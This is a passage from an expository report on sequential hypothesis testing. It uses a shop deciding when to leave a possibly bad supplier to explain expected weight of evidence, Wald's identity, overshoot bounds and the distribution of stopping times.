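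To estimate how soon it would leave a bad supplier, the shop should therefore use the average under "bad", even though it thinks that hypothesis unlikely. Weighting the two cases by its current beliefs would give 0.1 × 0.081 − 0.9 × 0.081 = −0.065. This is the change in log-odds the shop should expect from the next report, but it doesn't show how long a bad supplier would go undetected.

Measurements on a scale need a different formula. If they follow a normal distribution with the same variance under both hypotheses,

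D = (difference of means)² / (2 × variance)

Suppose the shop also weighs bags of coffee. A good supplier's bags average 1,000 grams and a bad one's 990, with a standard deviation of 20 grams in both cases. Weighing one bag is worth 10² / (2 × 20²) = 0.125 nats on average, about 1.5 times as much as an inspection. If the averages differed by only 5 grams, it would be worth a quarter as much.

The squared difference is also a good guide to the average worth of a yes-or-no observation, as long as the two probabilities are close together and not near 0 or 1. If bad suppliers failed 55% of inspections and good ones 45%, instead of 60% and 40%, the gap would be half as wide and the average would fall from 0.081 to 0.020, making each report worth about a quarter as much.

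### How widely the evidence varies around its average

Turing also found a simple relation between the average weight of evidence and its spread. If the log-likelihood ratio has a normal distribution under the true hypothesis, then in nats

variance = 2 × mean

and under the false hypothesis it has a normal distribution with the same variance and the opposite mean. Turing's earlier result explains why. The average factor in favour of the wrong hypothesis must be 1, and for a normal distribution that average is e raised to the power (variance/2 − mean). It equals 1 only if the variance is twice the mean. The coffee bags fit exactly, with a mean of 0.125 and a variance of 0.25. The inspections have only two outcomes and so cannot follow a normal distribution, but their variance of 0.158 is still close to twice 0.081.

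The evidence from an experiment can vary widely around its mean. In Good's example, an experiment yields 16 decibans on average, enough to multiply the odds by 40. The standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of the mean, which gives 12. The evidence has one chance in six of exceeding 28 decibans, a factor of about 630, and one in six of falling below 4, a factor of only 2.5. It even has one chance in 740 of favouring the wrong hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. Engineers who later met the same relation in radar found the variance disconcertingly large, and according to Good the same was true of Banburismus. He therefore advised anyone designing an experiment to look at the whole distribution of the evidence and not only its mean.

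### What a coarse record loses

The philosopher James Hawthorne uses the same average in the 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic. He uses it to measure how well an experiment tells two hypotheses apart, as part of an argument that evidence will probably lead people to the truth. He calls the logarithm of an outcome's likelihood ratio the "quality of the information" and its average under the true hypothesis the "expected quality of the information". Hawthorne works in bits, so the shop's inspection is worth 0.117 bits, which equals 0.081 nats. The averages of different kinds of independent observation also add up, so an inspection and a weighed bag are together worth 0.081 + 0.125 = 0.206 nats.

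Hawthorne also proves that describing the outcomes more coarsely can only lower the average. Suppose the inspector distinguishes minor faults from major ones but tells the shop only "fail":

| Outcome | Probability if bad | Probability if good | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Minor fault | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Major fault | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |

With all three outcomes, a report on a bad supplier is worth 0.4 × ln(2/3) + 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.167 nats on average, about twice as much as before. Lumping the faults together gives minor faults too much weight and major faults too little. The shop could halve the number of reports it needs by asking for the inspector's notes.

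A finer description adds nothing if the parts have the same likelihood ratio. Recording whether the inspector wrote in blue or black ink would not help if the choice of ink has nothing to do with the supplier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* proves again, by splitting outcomes, that the average is never negative. It starts from a single outcome, "something happened", which has probability 1 under both hypotheses and is worth 0. It then splits off the real outcomes one at a time, and no split can lower the total.

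### Frequent weak signals and rare strong ones

Two sources of evidence can have almost the same average and behave very differently. Suppose that 4% of a bad supplier's deliveries are contaminated, against 0.2% of a good one's. A contaminated delivery has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a clean one has a ratio of 0.96/0.998, or 0.962. If the supplier is bad, the average is

0.04 × ln 20 + 0.96 × ln 0.962 = 0.083

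which is almost exactly what an inspection is worth. But inspections move the shop towards its threshold in small steps, and deliveries mostly move it slightly the wrong way. Then one contaminated delivery arrives and does all the work. If it is the first delivery, it raises the probability of "bad" from 10% to 69%, far past the threshold of 1/3. A shop that relies on deliveries alone has an even chance of seeing nothing wrong in the first 17 from a bad supplier, and by then it will think better of the supplier than it did at the start.

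Turing's relation fails here because the evidence is far from normally distributed. The variance per delivery is more than four times the mean. The average weight of evidence also depends more on whether the supplier is good or bad. If the supplier is good, a delivery provides on average only 0.033 nats in its favour, because the shop would mostly see clean deliveries from a bad supplier too.

### Estimating the average from records

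In practice the shop can estimate its probabilities from old reports. Suppose 60 of 100 reports on suppliers that turned out to be bad were fails, compared with 40 of 100 reports on suppliers that turned out to be good. Putting 0.6 and 0.4 into the yes-or-no formula gives 0.081. The shop can get the same figure by averaging the log-likelihood ratios of the 100 reports on bad suppliers. Averaging also works when there are many kinds of outcome, or when the observations are measurements.

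Ordinary sampling error in one failure rate can nearly halve the estimate or raise it by more than half. With 100 reports, the standard error of each rate is about 5 percentage points. If the rate for good suppliers were still 40%, the average would be 0.046 with a true rate of 55% for bad suppliers and 0.127 with a true rate of 65%.

The estimate is also biased upwards. Even if bad and good suppliers failed equally often, their records would differ a little by chance, and the formula would count that difference as evidence. With 100 reports on each kind of supplier, this adds about 0.01 nats when there are two possible outcomes and the true rates are equal. With eleven grades of fault it adds about 0.1, more than a real inspection is worth. Finer descriptions are better only if the shop has enough records to estimate their likelihoods. One safeguard is to estimate the likelihood ratios from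 half of the records and average their logarithms over the other half, where the same chance differences are unlikely to recur.

### When a likelihood is zero

If good suppliers never sent a contaminated delivery, one such delivery would prove that the supplier was bad. Its likelihood ratio would be infinite, and so would the average under "bad", however rare contamination was. The shop would still have to wait for the first contaminated delivery, which takes 25 deliveries on average if the rate is 4%, but dividing the required log-odds by the infinite average would give zero. Under "good" the average stays finite, because every delivery is clean and has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.96 in favour of the supplier, or 0.041 nats.

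Hawthorne handles such observations separately, by asking how likely a decisive outcome is. If each of 19 observations has a 10% chance of refuting the false hypothesis, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86.5%. He gives the example of two theories, one on which protons decay very rarely and one on which they never decay. A single decay would refute the second theory, but physicists might have to watch trillions of protons to see one.

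A zero in the shop's records is usually weaker than that. If none of 100 deliveries from good suppliers was contaminated, the true rate could easily be 1%. A common remedy is to add a small amount to every count before calculating the rates. Suppose 4 of 100 deliveries from bad suppliers were contaminated. Adding one to each count gives rates of 5/102 and 1/102, a likelihood ratio of 5 and an average of 0.040 nats. Adding a half gives a ratio of 9 and an average of 0.059 nats. The shop cannot tell from its records which is closer, because that depends on how often good suppliers send contaminated deliveries, and the records contain no examples.

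## Calculating the expected number of observations before the switch

The shop needs its log-odds to rise by 1.504 nats, and a report on a bad supplier adds 0.0811 on average. Dividing 1.504 by 0.0811 gives 18.5 reports. The exact average is 20, because the last report carries the log-odds slightly past the threshold. For any agent with two hypotheses, two actions and independent observations, the full procedure is:

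1. Find the threshold odds, C/B, from the payoffs.
2. Divide them by the prior odds to get the required likelihood ratio. If it is below 1, the agent should switch now.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the required likelihood ratio.
4. Find the mean log-likelihood ratio of one observation, assuming that the hypothesis that would justify the switch is true.
5. Divide the logarithm by the mean. This estimate is never too high, but it can be much too low.
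6. Correct for overshoot by adding its average to the logarithm before dividing. If every observation moves the log-odds up or down by the same amount, round the required surplus up to a whole number and divide it by the average surplus per observation.
7. Work out the average wait for the first observation that favours the hypothesis. If the estimate is shorter than that, it is wrong.

The result is an average over cases in which the hypothesis is true. In the shop example, this is the average number of reports received before the shop drops a bad supplier. The average is higher than the most typical number because a few very long runs raise it.

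### Why dividing works

After 19 reports on a bad supplier, the log-odds have risen by 1.54 on average, which is just past the threshold. But the shop does not wait for a fixed number of reports. It switches as soon as its log-odds reach the threshold, which usually happens after a run of fails. Stopping at such a favourable moment might seem to give the shop more evidence per report than usual. It doesn't, because of a result known as Wald's identity:

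average total at stopping = average number of observations × average per observation

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the theory of tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. According to *Wald-Kernel* (Teng and Ertin, 2015), these tests were originally meant to reduce the number of factory inspections.

LibreTexts' *Random Stopping Trials* gives a short proof. Suppose the inspector keeps sending reports forever and the shop reads them one at a time until it switches. Each report the shop reads adds its log-likelihood ratio to the total, and reports sent after the switch add nothing.

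Take the tenth report. Whether the shop reads it depends only on the first nine. If the supplier is bad, the first nine results don't change the probabilities for the tenth, so when the shop does read the tenth report, it adds 0.0811 on average, like any other. Its contribution to the average total is therefore

P(the shop reads the tenth report) × 0.0811

The same is true of every other report. Adding up the contributions gives 0.0811 times the sum of all these probabilities, and that sum is the average number of reports the shop reads. (If the shop always read exactly three reports, for example, the sum would be 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 and so on.)

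When the shop switches, its log-odds have risen by the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio plus the overshoot. Putting this into Wald's identity and rearranging gives

expected count = (ln(required likelihood ratio) + average overshoot) / mean log-likelihood ratio

Ignoring the overshoot gives the simple formula, ln(required likelihood ratio) / mean log-likelihood ratio. Because the overshoot cannot be negative, this formula never overestimates the expected number of observations.

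### When the identity fails

The proof assumes that the shop decides whether to stop without seeing the next report. Suppose instead that it stopped just before the first pass, which would require knowing the next report in advance. With a bad supplier, it would read 1.5 reports on average, all fails, so the average surplus would be 1.5, but the identity would give only 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the shop stops just after reading the first pass, it reads 2.5 reports on average and the average surplus is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, as the identity requires.

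The average count must also be finite. LibreTexts gives the example of a gambler who wins 1 for each head, loses 1 for each tail, and stops as soon as they are ahead. With a fair coin this is certain to happen eventually, so the gambler always stops with a gain of 1. Each toss adds 0 on average, so if the average number of tosses were finite, the average gain would be 0. The average number of tosses must therefore be infinite. Similarly, a shop whose supplier failed exactly half its inspections would be certain to switch eventually, but its average wait would be infinite.

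With a good supplier, the shop's log-odds tend to fall. The shop has an 80% chance of never switching, so the average number of observations before a switch is again infinite. Dividing 1.504 by −0.0811 gives −18.5, which cannot be a number of observations.

With a bad supplier, the average is finite. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove this for a similar problem by temporarily capping the count. Suppose the shop gives up after a thousand reports if it has not switched by then. The count is now certainly finite, so the identity holds. The log-odds cannot have risen by more than 1.504 plus the 0.405 of a single fail, so the average count is at most

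(1.504 + 0.405) / 0.0811 = 23.5

The same limit holds for any cap on the number of reports, however large, so it also holds without one. Together with the simple formula, this limit puts the true average between 18.5 and 23.5 reports.

### The exact count for the shop

For the shop, we can do better than a range. It switches when fails outnumber passes by four. The surplus changes by one with each report, so it cannot jump from three to five, and the log-odds have always risen by exactly 4 × 0.405 = 1.622 at the first switch. The overshoot is 0.118 every time, and

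1.622 / 0.0811 = 20

The logarithms cancel, so the shop can divide the surplus it needs by the average surplus per report, which gives 4 / 0.2 = 20 reports.

A method that LibreTexts applies to the coin-tossing gambler confirms this without Wald's identity. Let *m* be the average number of reports it takes to raise the surplus by one. The first report is a fail with probability 0.6, and then the shop is done. Otherwise it is a pass, which leaves the shop one step further back with two steps to gain, and these take 2*m* more reports on average. So

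m = 1 + 0.4 × 2m

which gives *m* = 5. Raising the surplus by four takes four times as long.

Only the current odds matter, so the shop can repeat the calculation at any time. If the first two reports are fails, further reports must include two more fails than passes, which takes another 10 reports on average. If the first three reports are passes instead, further reports must include seven more fails than passes, which takes another 35 on average.

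The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Average sample number* gives exact formulas for observations like these, which have two outcomes of equal and opposite weight. It describes the corresponding formulas for other observations as generally approximate, because the total usually overshoots the threshold instead of landing exactly on it.

### An alarm that rarely sounds

The approximation can be poor. Suppose the shop has no inspector but has a sensor that checks each delivery. The sensor sounds an alarm with probability 0.05 if the supplier is bad and 0.001 if it is good. An alarm multiplies the odds of "bad" by 50, and a silent delivery multiplies them by 0.95/0.999, or 0.951. If the supplier is bad, the average is

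0.05 × ln 50 + 0.95 × ln 0.951 = 0.148

This is nearly twice as much evidence as an inspection provides on average. The shop still needs a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so the simple formula gives 1.504 / 0.148, or about 10 deliveries.

That answer cannot be right. Each delivery without an alarm lowers the odds that the supplier is bad, so the shop will never switch before the first alarm. With a 0.05 chance of an alarm at each delivery, the first alarm takes 20 deliveries on average. The true average for the switch is slightly higher, at 21.9, because a long run of deliveries without an alarm can offset most of the evidence from one alarm. If the run is longer than 47 deliveries, one alarm no longer brings the shop to its threshold. A bad supplier has an 8.5% chance of getting through its first 48 deliveries without an alarm, and the shop then needs at least two alarms to switch.

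The simple formula fails because an alarm pushes the log-odds well past the threshold. An alarm adds 3.91 nats, but the shop needed only 1.50 at the start. The average overshoot is 1.73 nats, which is more than the distance from the prior to the threshold.

Overshoot matters less when the threshold is further away. If the shop's prior for "bad" were one in a million, the simple formula would give 89 deliveries, and overshoot would add only about 11 more. The shop would then need several alarms, and only the last could overshoot.

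The shop might prefer to stop watching if no alarm has sounded after a certain number of deliveries. Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses Wald's identity to work out this case. If an alarm has probability *p*, and the shop stops at the first alarm or after *n* deliveries, the average number of deliveries is

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p

With a limit of 48 deliveries, the shop watches 18.3 on average if the supplier is bad and 46.9 if it is good.

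### Limits on the error

Most evidence falls somewhere between the inspections, where overshoot is small and constant, and the alarm, where it dominates. The inspector's fuller notes, which separate minor faults from major ones, are an example. They are worth 0.167 nats per report if the supplier is bad, so the simple formula gives 9.0 reports. The largest possible step comes from a major fault and is ln 3, or 1.099, which limits the average to

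(1.504 + 1.099) / 0.167 = 15.5

An exact calculation, which adds up the possible sequences of faults and passes, gives an average of about 12 reports. The notes therefore save the shop about 8 of its 20 reports, slightly less than the half given by the simple formula.

Wald published limits on the expected count with the original test. A year later, in *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*, Wald (1946) described them as "far apart and of little practical value" when the average step is near zero, and derived tighter ones for that case. The original limits are far apart there because calculating them means dividing any uncertainty about the overshoot by the average step. Suppose the shop keeps multiplying and dividing by 1.5, but its supplier fails 51% of inspections. A report then adds only 0.0081 nats on average, so an uncertainty about the overshoot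 as large as the step from one fail leaves a range of 50 reports in the expected count.

Some observations have no largest step. The shop's bags of coffee are one example, since an extremely light bag could add any amount to the log-odds. Lorden (1970), in *On Excess Over the Boundary*, found a limit on the average overshoot that holds wherever the threshold is:

average overshoot ≤ average of (positive part of step)² / average step

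The positive part of a step is the step if it raises the log-odds and zero otherwise. For the bags, the limit is 0.183 / 0.125 = 1.47 nats, so the expected count is between 12.0 and 23.8 bags. *Inequalities for the Overshoot* (Chang, 1994) later gave simpler proofs and improved some of Lorden's results.

Lorden's upper bound on the average overshoot is useful only when nothing better is available. For the inspections, the bound is 1.22 nats, which is ten times the actual average and three times the evidence from a single fail.

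A closer estimate comes from the value that the average overshoot approaches as the threshold moves further away. Kalimulina and Kelbert (2026), in *Uniform Lorden-type bounds for overshoot moments for standard exponential families*, give it as

average of H² / (2 × average of H)

where *H* is the height of the total when it first rises above its starting point. Each new record is a jump of this kind, and one of them eventually carries the total over the threshold. A long jump is more likely than a short one to be the jump that does so, which explains the square. The threshold falls halfway along that jump on average, which explains the 2.

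For the bags, the formula gives about 0.32 nats, so the expected count is (1.504 + 0.32) / 0.125, or 14.6 bags. The simple formula gives 12.0, which is too low by almost a fifth.

Kalimulina and Kelbert also prove that when the average step is small, the average overshoot is at most half of Lorden's limit, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the threshold moves away. Their theorem doesn't give the constants in that term, so the shop couldn't rely on the tighter limit for a threshold as close as 1.5 nats. The theorem also doesn't apply to evidence that arrives in fixed steps, such as the inspections.

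### Stopping at either of two thresholds

Wald's original test has a second threshold, at which the tester stops and accepts the rival hypothesis. Suppose the shop cancels the reports if passes ever outnumber fails by four, which would lower its probability of "bad" to 2.1%. A bad supplier then has an 83.5% chance of reaching the shop's threshold for switching first and a 16.5% chance of reaching the threshold for cancelling. The average surplus of fails at stopping is

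0.835 × 4 − 0.165 × 4 = 2.68

and dividing by 0.2 gives 13.4 reports. A good supplier also takes 13.4 reports on average, whereas with a single threshold the average was infinite. In return for the shorter wait, the shop keeps one bad supplier in six.

A supplier that fails exactly half its inspections needs a different method, because the average surplus per report is zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Random Walks, Large Deviations, and Martingales* uses a companion to Wald's identity for such cases:

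average squared total at stopping = variance of one step × average number of observations

The shop starts with a surplus of 0 and stops at +4 or −4, so the squared surplus always ends at 16. Each observation changes the surplus by +1 or −1 with equal probability, which raises the squared surplus by 1 on average. The expected number of observations is therefore 16.

For other kinds of evidence, Teng and Ertin give Wald's approximate formula. Let *f* be the probability of switching if the supplier is good and *m* the probability of missing a bad one. If the supplier is bad,

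expected count ≈ [(1 − m) ln((1 − m)/f) + m ln(m/(1 − f))] / mean log-likelihood ratio

With *f* and *m* both equal to 0.165, this gives 13.4 again. Teng and Ertin state that the formula assumes a single observation moves the log-odds very little compared with the distance to either threshold. An alarm moves the log-odds 2.6 times the distance to the shop's threshold, so the formula would be no more useful there than the simple one. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, in many applications the overshoot matters more than the presence of the opposite threshold.

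### What changes the count most

The next table varies the shop's prior and the accuracy of the inspections, with the payoffs unchanged and the threshold fixed at 1/3. An accuracy of 0.6 means that a bad supplier fails an inspection with probability 0.6 and a good one passes with the same probability.

| Accuracy | Prior for "bad" | Required likelihood ratio | Average nats per report | Surplus needed | Simple formula | Expected reports |
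|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | 4.5 | 0.020 | 8 | 75 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 4.5 | 0.081 | 4 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 4.5 | 0.549 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 4.5 | 1.758 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1% | 49.5 | 0.081 | 10 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 499.5 | 0.081 | 16 | 77 | 80 |

The simple formula is within about 8% of the right answer when the shop needs many reports. It is least accurate when each report is strong. At an accuracy of 0.9, it gives less than one report, which is impossible.

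Lowering the prior from 10% to 0.1% divides the prior odds by 111 but only multiplies the expected number of reports by four. The expected number depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, so each tenfold fall in the odds adds the same number of reports, about 28 before rounding. Even a shop that began with a prior of one in a million would need only 165 reports on average to leave a bad supplier.

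The same logarithm also includes the stakes. If the loss from leaving a good supplier were five times the gain from leaving a bad one, rather than half that gain, the shop would need 50 reports instead of 20.

The expected number of reports is much more sensitive to the inspector's accuracy than to the prior odds. Reducing the accuracy from 0.6 to 0.55 halves the inspector's edge over a coin toss and raises the number from 20 to 80. Dividing the prior odds by 111 would have the same effect. At an accuracy of 0.51, the shop would need 1,900 reports.

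Halving the edge hurts the shop in two ways. A fail now adds only about half as much to the log-odds, so the shop needs a surplus of eight instead of four. The surplus also grows half as fast, because a bad supplier produces on average 0.1 more fails than passes per report instead of 0.2. Together these multiply the count by four. For accuracies near one half, the average worth of a report is close to

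8 × (accuracy − 0.5)²

and the expected count is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse square of the edge. The same pattern holds for the bags of coffee. If bad suppliers' bags were 5 grams light instead of 10, the simple formula would give 48 bags instead of 12.

The inverse-square rule applies when each observation becomes less discriminating, not when strong evidence merely becomes rarer. If the alarm sounded half as often for both kinds of supplier, each alarm would still multiply the odds by 50, so the shop would wait about twice as long, not four times.

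A shop that wants to act sooner will therefore usually gain more from improving its inspections than from estimating its prior more carefully. At a prior of 10%, raising the accuracy from 0.6 to 0.75 saves 16 of the 20 reports, while doubling the prior odds would save 10.

### Whether another rule could be faster

The shop could leave bad suppliers sooner by lowering its threshold, but it would then leave more good ones, so a fair comparison between rules has to hold the risk of a false switch constant. Under the shop's rule, the probability that a good supplier ever produces a surplus of four fails is (2/3)⁴, or 19.8%.

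Agrawal and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee can be faster than a certain limit. Their theorem covers every rule that is sure to switch eventually if the supplier is bad and that has a probability of at most α of ever switching if it is good. For all such rules, if the supplier is bad,

expected count ≥ ln(1/α) / mean log-likelihood ratio

With α = 0.198, the limit is 1.622 / 0.0811, which is exactly 20. No other way of reading the reports could reduce the average number needed before leaving a bad supplier without making false switches more likely.

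The proof combines Wald's identity with the fact that discarding part of a record can't increase its expected log-likelihood ratio. Wald's identity shows that, when the supplier is bad, the expected log-likelihood ratio of all the reports the shop reads before it stops equals the expected number of reports times the mean log-likelihood ratio of one report. Now suppose we keep only the fact of whether the shop ever switched. The shop switches with probability 1 if the supplier is bad and at most α if it is good, so the expected log-likelihood ratio of this fact is at least ln(1/α). The full record's must be at least as large, so the expected number of reports is at least ln(1/α) divided by the mean log-likelihood ratio of one report.

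The theorem also shows that the simple formula's answer of 18.5 reports is a lower limit: any rule with a false-switch probability of 1/4.5, or 22.2%, needs at least that many on average. The shop averages 20 because its surplus can only be a whole number, but the extra evidence lowers its false-switch probability.

The alarm shows this more clearly. It takes 21.9 deliveries on average, compared with 10 for the simple formula, but it protects much better against a false switch. A shop using the alarm has only about a 5% chance of ever leaving a good supplier, and the limit for that guarantee is about 20 deliveries.

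A statistician who only needs to keep the false-switch probability below 22.2% would not need the extra protection. Wald's test with a single threshold stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, and overshoot makes its real error rate lower than α. In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) modify the running total to avoid overshoot, which improves on the standard test at the same guaranteed error rate. Their method would not help the shop decide when to switch, because the shop's threshold comes from its payoffs, and if it altered the running total, it would no longer be acting on its own odds.

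Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that Wald's test, which uses two thresholds, needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same two error rates.

Agrawal and colleagues' limit also holds when "good" covers a range of suppliers. The formula then uses the smallest mean log-likelihood ratio between the true supplier and any good one. Suppose that good suppliers can fail anywhere from 30% to 45% of inspections and that the shop wants the same 19.8% guarantee against leaving any of them. A bad supplier that fails 60% is hardest to tell from a good one that fails 45%, and the mean log-likelihood ratio between those two is only 0.045 nats per report. Any rule with this guarantee needs at least 36 reports on average to leave the bad supplier.

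## How far the actual count can stray from the average

A shop with a bad supplier reads 20 reports on average before its first switch, but few shops switch near that point. The most common count is four, the fewest possible, which occurs when the supplier fails its first four inspections (probability 0.6⁴, or 13%). Half of the shops have switched by the twelfth report, and about one in a hundred needs more than 110.

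To switch for the first time at report *n*, a shop must have a surplus of four fails after *n* reports and must never have had one before. Of all the sequences that end with a surplus of four, a fraction 4/n reach it for the first time at the last report, so

P(first switch at report n) = (4/n) × P(surplus of four after n reports)

Six reports show where the fraction comes from. A surplus of four then means five fails and one pass, and the pass can come in any of six places. If it comes fifth or sixth, the shop has already switched after four straight fails. That leaves four sequences out of six, with a total probability of 4 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4 = 12.4%. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose *k* reports out of *n*, the full formula is

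P(first switch at report n) = (4/n) × C(n, (n + 4)/2) × 0.6^((n + 4)/2) × 0.4^((n − 4)/2)

for n = 4, 6, 8 and so on. Odd counts cannot occur, because an odd number of reports always leaves an odd surplus. For a shop that needs some other surplus, that number replaces each 4.

| Report | First switch at this report | First switch by this report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 25.4% |
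| 8 | 10.5% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 44.5% |
| 12 | 7.1% | 51.5% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 70.2% |
| 44 | 0.8% | 90.4% |
| 62 | 0.4% | 95.3% |
| 110 | 0.06% | 99.0% |

The average is so far above the median because the count cannot fall below four but has no upper limit. Early passes also leave a shop further from its threshold than it was at the start. A shop that has not switched after 44 reports will wait for another 29 on average, longer than it expected at the start. The slowest tenth of shops account for about a third of the average of 20.

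The standard deviation of the count is 22, slightly more than the average itself. It comes from a second identity of Wald's, which gives

variance of count = average count × variance of one observation / (mean of one observation)²

when the log-odds always stop at the same value. For the shop this is 20 × 0.158 / 0.0811², or 480, and the square root is 22. If the evidence also obeys Turing's relation, so that the variance of one observation is about twice its mean, the formula simplifies to

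standard deviation / average count ≈ √(2 / rise in log-odds needed)

More accurate inspections shorten the average wait, but the standard deviation stays about the same relative to that average. At an accuracy of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the average is 80 reports and the standard deviation is 89. The count is more predictable, relative to its average, when the agent's starting belief is further from the point at which it would change its decision. At an accuracy of 0.6, a shop that starts with a one-in-a-million belief that its supplier is bad needs 165 reports on average, with a standard deviation of only 63.

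### When the supplier is good

With a good supplier, the shop has a 19.8% chance of ever making a false switch. To derive this figure, let *x* be the probability that fails ever get one ahead of passes. The first report is a fail with probability 0.4, and that is enough. If it is a pass, fails must make up two steps, which happens with probability x². So

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and 2/3 is correct because a good supplier's passes tend to pull ahead of its failures. For failures to get four ahead, they must extend their lead by one four times, which has probability (2/3)⁴.

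For most kinds of evidence there is no such exact calculation, but there is a simple upper limit. If a hypothesis is false, the probability that the likelihood ratio in its favour ever reaches *R* is at most 1/*R*. Agrawal and colleagues credit this limit to the mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. The shop needs a ratio of 4.5, so its risk of a false switch is at most 1/4.5, or 22.2%.

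Ville's inequality follows from Turing's result that the average factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. Suppose the supplier is good, and the shop stops at its first switch or after a thousand reports, whichever comes first. Each report leaves the average factor unchanged, so the average at stopping is still 1. The factor is at least 4.5 whenever the shop has switched and is never negative otherwise, so the probability of a switch times 4.5 cannot exceed 1. The same argument works for any limit on the number of reports. It doesn't require independent observations, as long as the agent uses the correct likelihoods.

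Because of overshoot, the shop's factor at a switch is always 5.06, which lowers the actual risk to 1/5.06, or 19.8%.

Before it reads any reports, the shop can work out how likely it is to switch at all:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.198 = 27.8%

In a group of a thousand such shops, 100 have bad suppliers, and all of them eventually switch. About 178 of the 900 shops with good suppliers switch too. So only 100 of the 278 switches are right, or 36%, which is also the probability each shop assigns to "bad" when it switches. Switching is still the better action on the evidence each shop has, because that probability is above the threshold of 1/3.

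The remaining 72.2% of shops never switch, so the average over all shops is infinite. The figure of 20 applies only to shops that have a bad supplier or to shops that do switch.

### Early and late switches

A shop that switches after four straight fails and one that switches after 100 reports should both put the probability of "bad" at 36%. Any sequence that ends in a first switch has four more fails than passes, so it is (2/3)⁴ times as probable from a good supplier as from a bad one, whether it contains four reports or 100. The chance of a first switch at any given report is therefore 19.8% as high with a good supplier as with a bad one, and among shops that do switch, the number of reports has the same distribution in both cases. False switches, like correct ones, take 20 reports on average, with a median of 12.

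*An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (Dörpinghaus, Roldán and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for Wald's test with two thresholds. Once an observer knows which hypothesis the test has chosen, the time the test took gives no further information about which one is true. The proof assumes equally likely hypotheses, symmetric noise, thresholds at equal distances, and log-odds that land exactly on a threshold.

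Landing exactly on the threshold is essential. The sensor described earlier, whose alarm multiplies the odds of "bad" by 50, can push the shop's probability of "bad" far past it. If the alarm sounds at the first delivery, that probability rises to 85%. If it first sounds after 47 silent deliveries, the probability reaches only 34%. With this sensor, an early switch is therefore much more likely to be right than a late one.

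A shop's not switching is also evidence about the supplier. Suppose someone hears only that a shop has read 44 reports and never switched. The chance of this is 9.6% if the supplier is bad and 82% if it is good, so the probability that the supplier is bad falls from 10% to 1.3%.

### Switching back

When the shop first switches, its surplus is exactly four. One more pass cuts the surplus to three and the probability of "bad" to 27.3%, and the shop goes back to its old supplier. Even if that supplier really is bad, the chance that the surplus ever falls back to three is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so most shops that are right to switch will switch back at least once.

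The first switch takes 20 reports on average, and the lasting switch, after which the preferred action never changes back, takes 40. After each switch away from a bad supplier, the shop has a 2/3 chance of going back, so it goes back twice on average. Each return comes after an average of 5 reports, and the shop needs another 5 on average to regain a surplus of four and switch again, so two returns add 20 reports. A shop with a bad supplier therefore changes supplier five times on average, counting both directions.

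When a shop switches, it can't tell whether the switch will last, because that depends on reports it hasn't read yet. At the first switch, the probability that the supplier is bad and the shop will never go back is 0.36 × 1/3, or 12%. By the time the surplus reaches ten, the probability that the supplier is bad is 86.5%, and if it is bad, the surplus has only a 6% chance of ever falling back to three. The probability that the shop has switched for good is then about 81%.

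If the supplier is good, the shop always returns to it eventually. A false switch lasts 5 reports on average, and afterwards there is a 2/3 chance of another. A shop that makes one false switch will therefore make three in total on average, and spend 15 reports with the other supplier. If the reports stopped after a switch, or if the shop couldn't go back, a false switch could be permanent.

### A guaranteed number of reports

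A shop might want to know how many reports would give it a 90% chance of being past its threshold if the supplier is bad. Hawthorne's Probabilistic Refutation Theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, provides a number for any pair of hypotheses, as long as no outcome is possible under the true one and impossible under the other. In this report's terms, if the hypothesis is true, then after *n* observations

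P(likelihood ratio above R) > 1 − (1/n) × (ln γ)² / (D − ln(R)/n)²

Here *R* is the required likelihood ratio and *D* is the mean log-likelihood ratio. γ limits how strongly a single outcome can count against the rival hypothesis, since every outcome must be at least γ times as probable under the rival as under the true hypothesis. The theorem also requires γ to be below 1/e², or about 0.135, which makes (ln γ)² at least 4. For the shop, *R* is 4.5 and *D* is 0.0811. A fail is 2/3 as probable from a good supplier as from a bad one, but 2/3 is above the theorem's limit, so the shop must use a smaller γ.

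With these values, the shop needs about 6,100 reports to guarantee a 90% chance. Below about 645 reports, the formula gives a negative probability, so it guarantees nothing.

The true requirement is far lower. After *n* reports on a bad supplier, the surplus of fails is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.2n and a variance of 0.96n. It has a 90% chance of being at least four after about 75 reports. (A shop has a 90% chance of having switched at some point by report 44, but some of those shops will have gone back.)

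Most of the difference arises because the formula uses (ln γ)² in place of the variance of a single report, which is 0.158. This overstates the variability of the evidence by a factor of about 25. Using the true variance reduces the answer from 6,100 reports to about 280. The rest of the difference arises because the limit has the form of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given variance, including ones with much heavier tails than a sum of many small independent steps can have.

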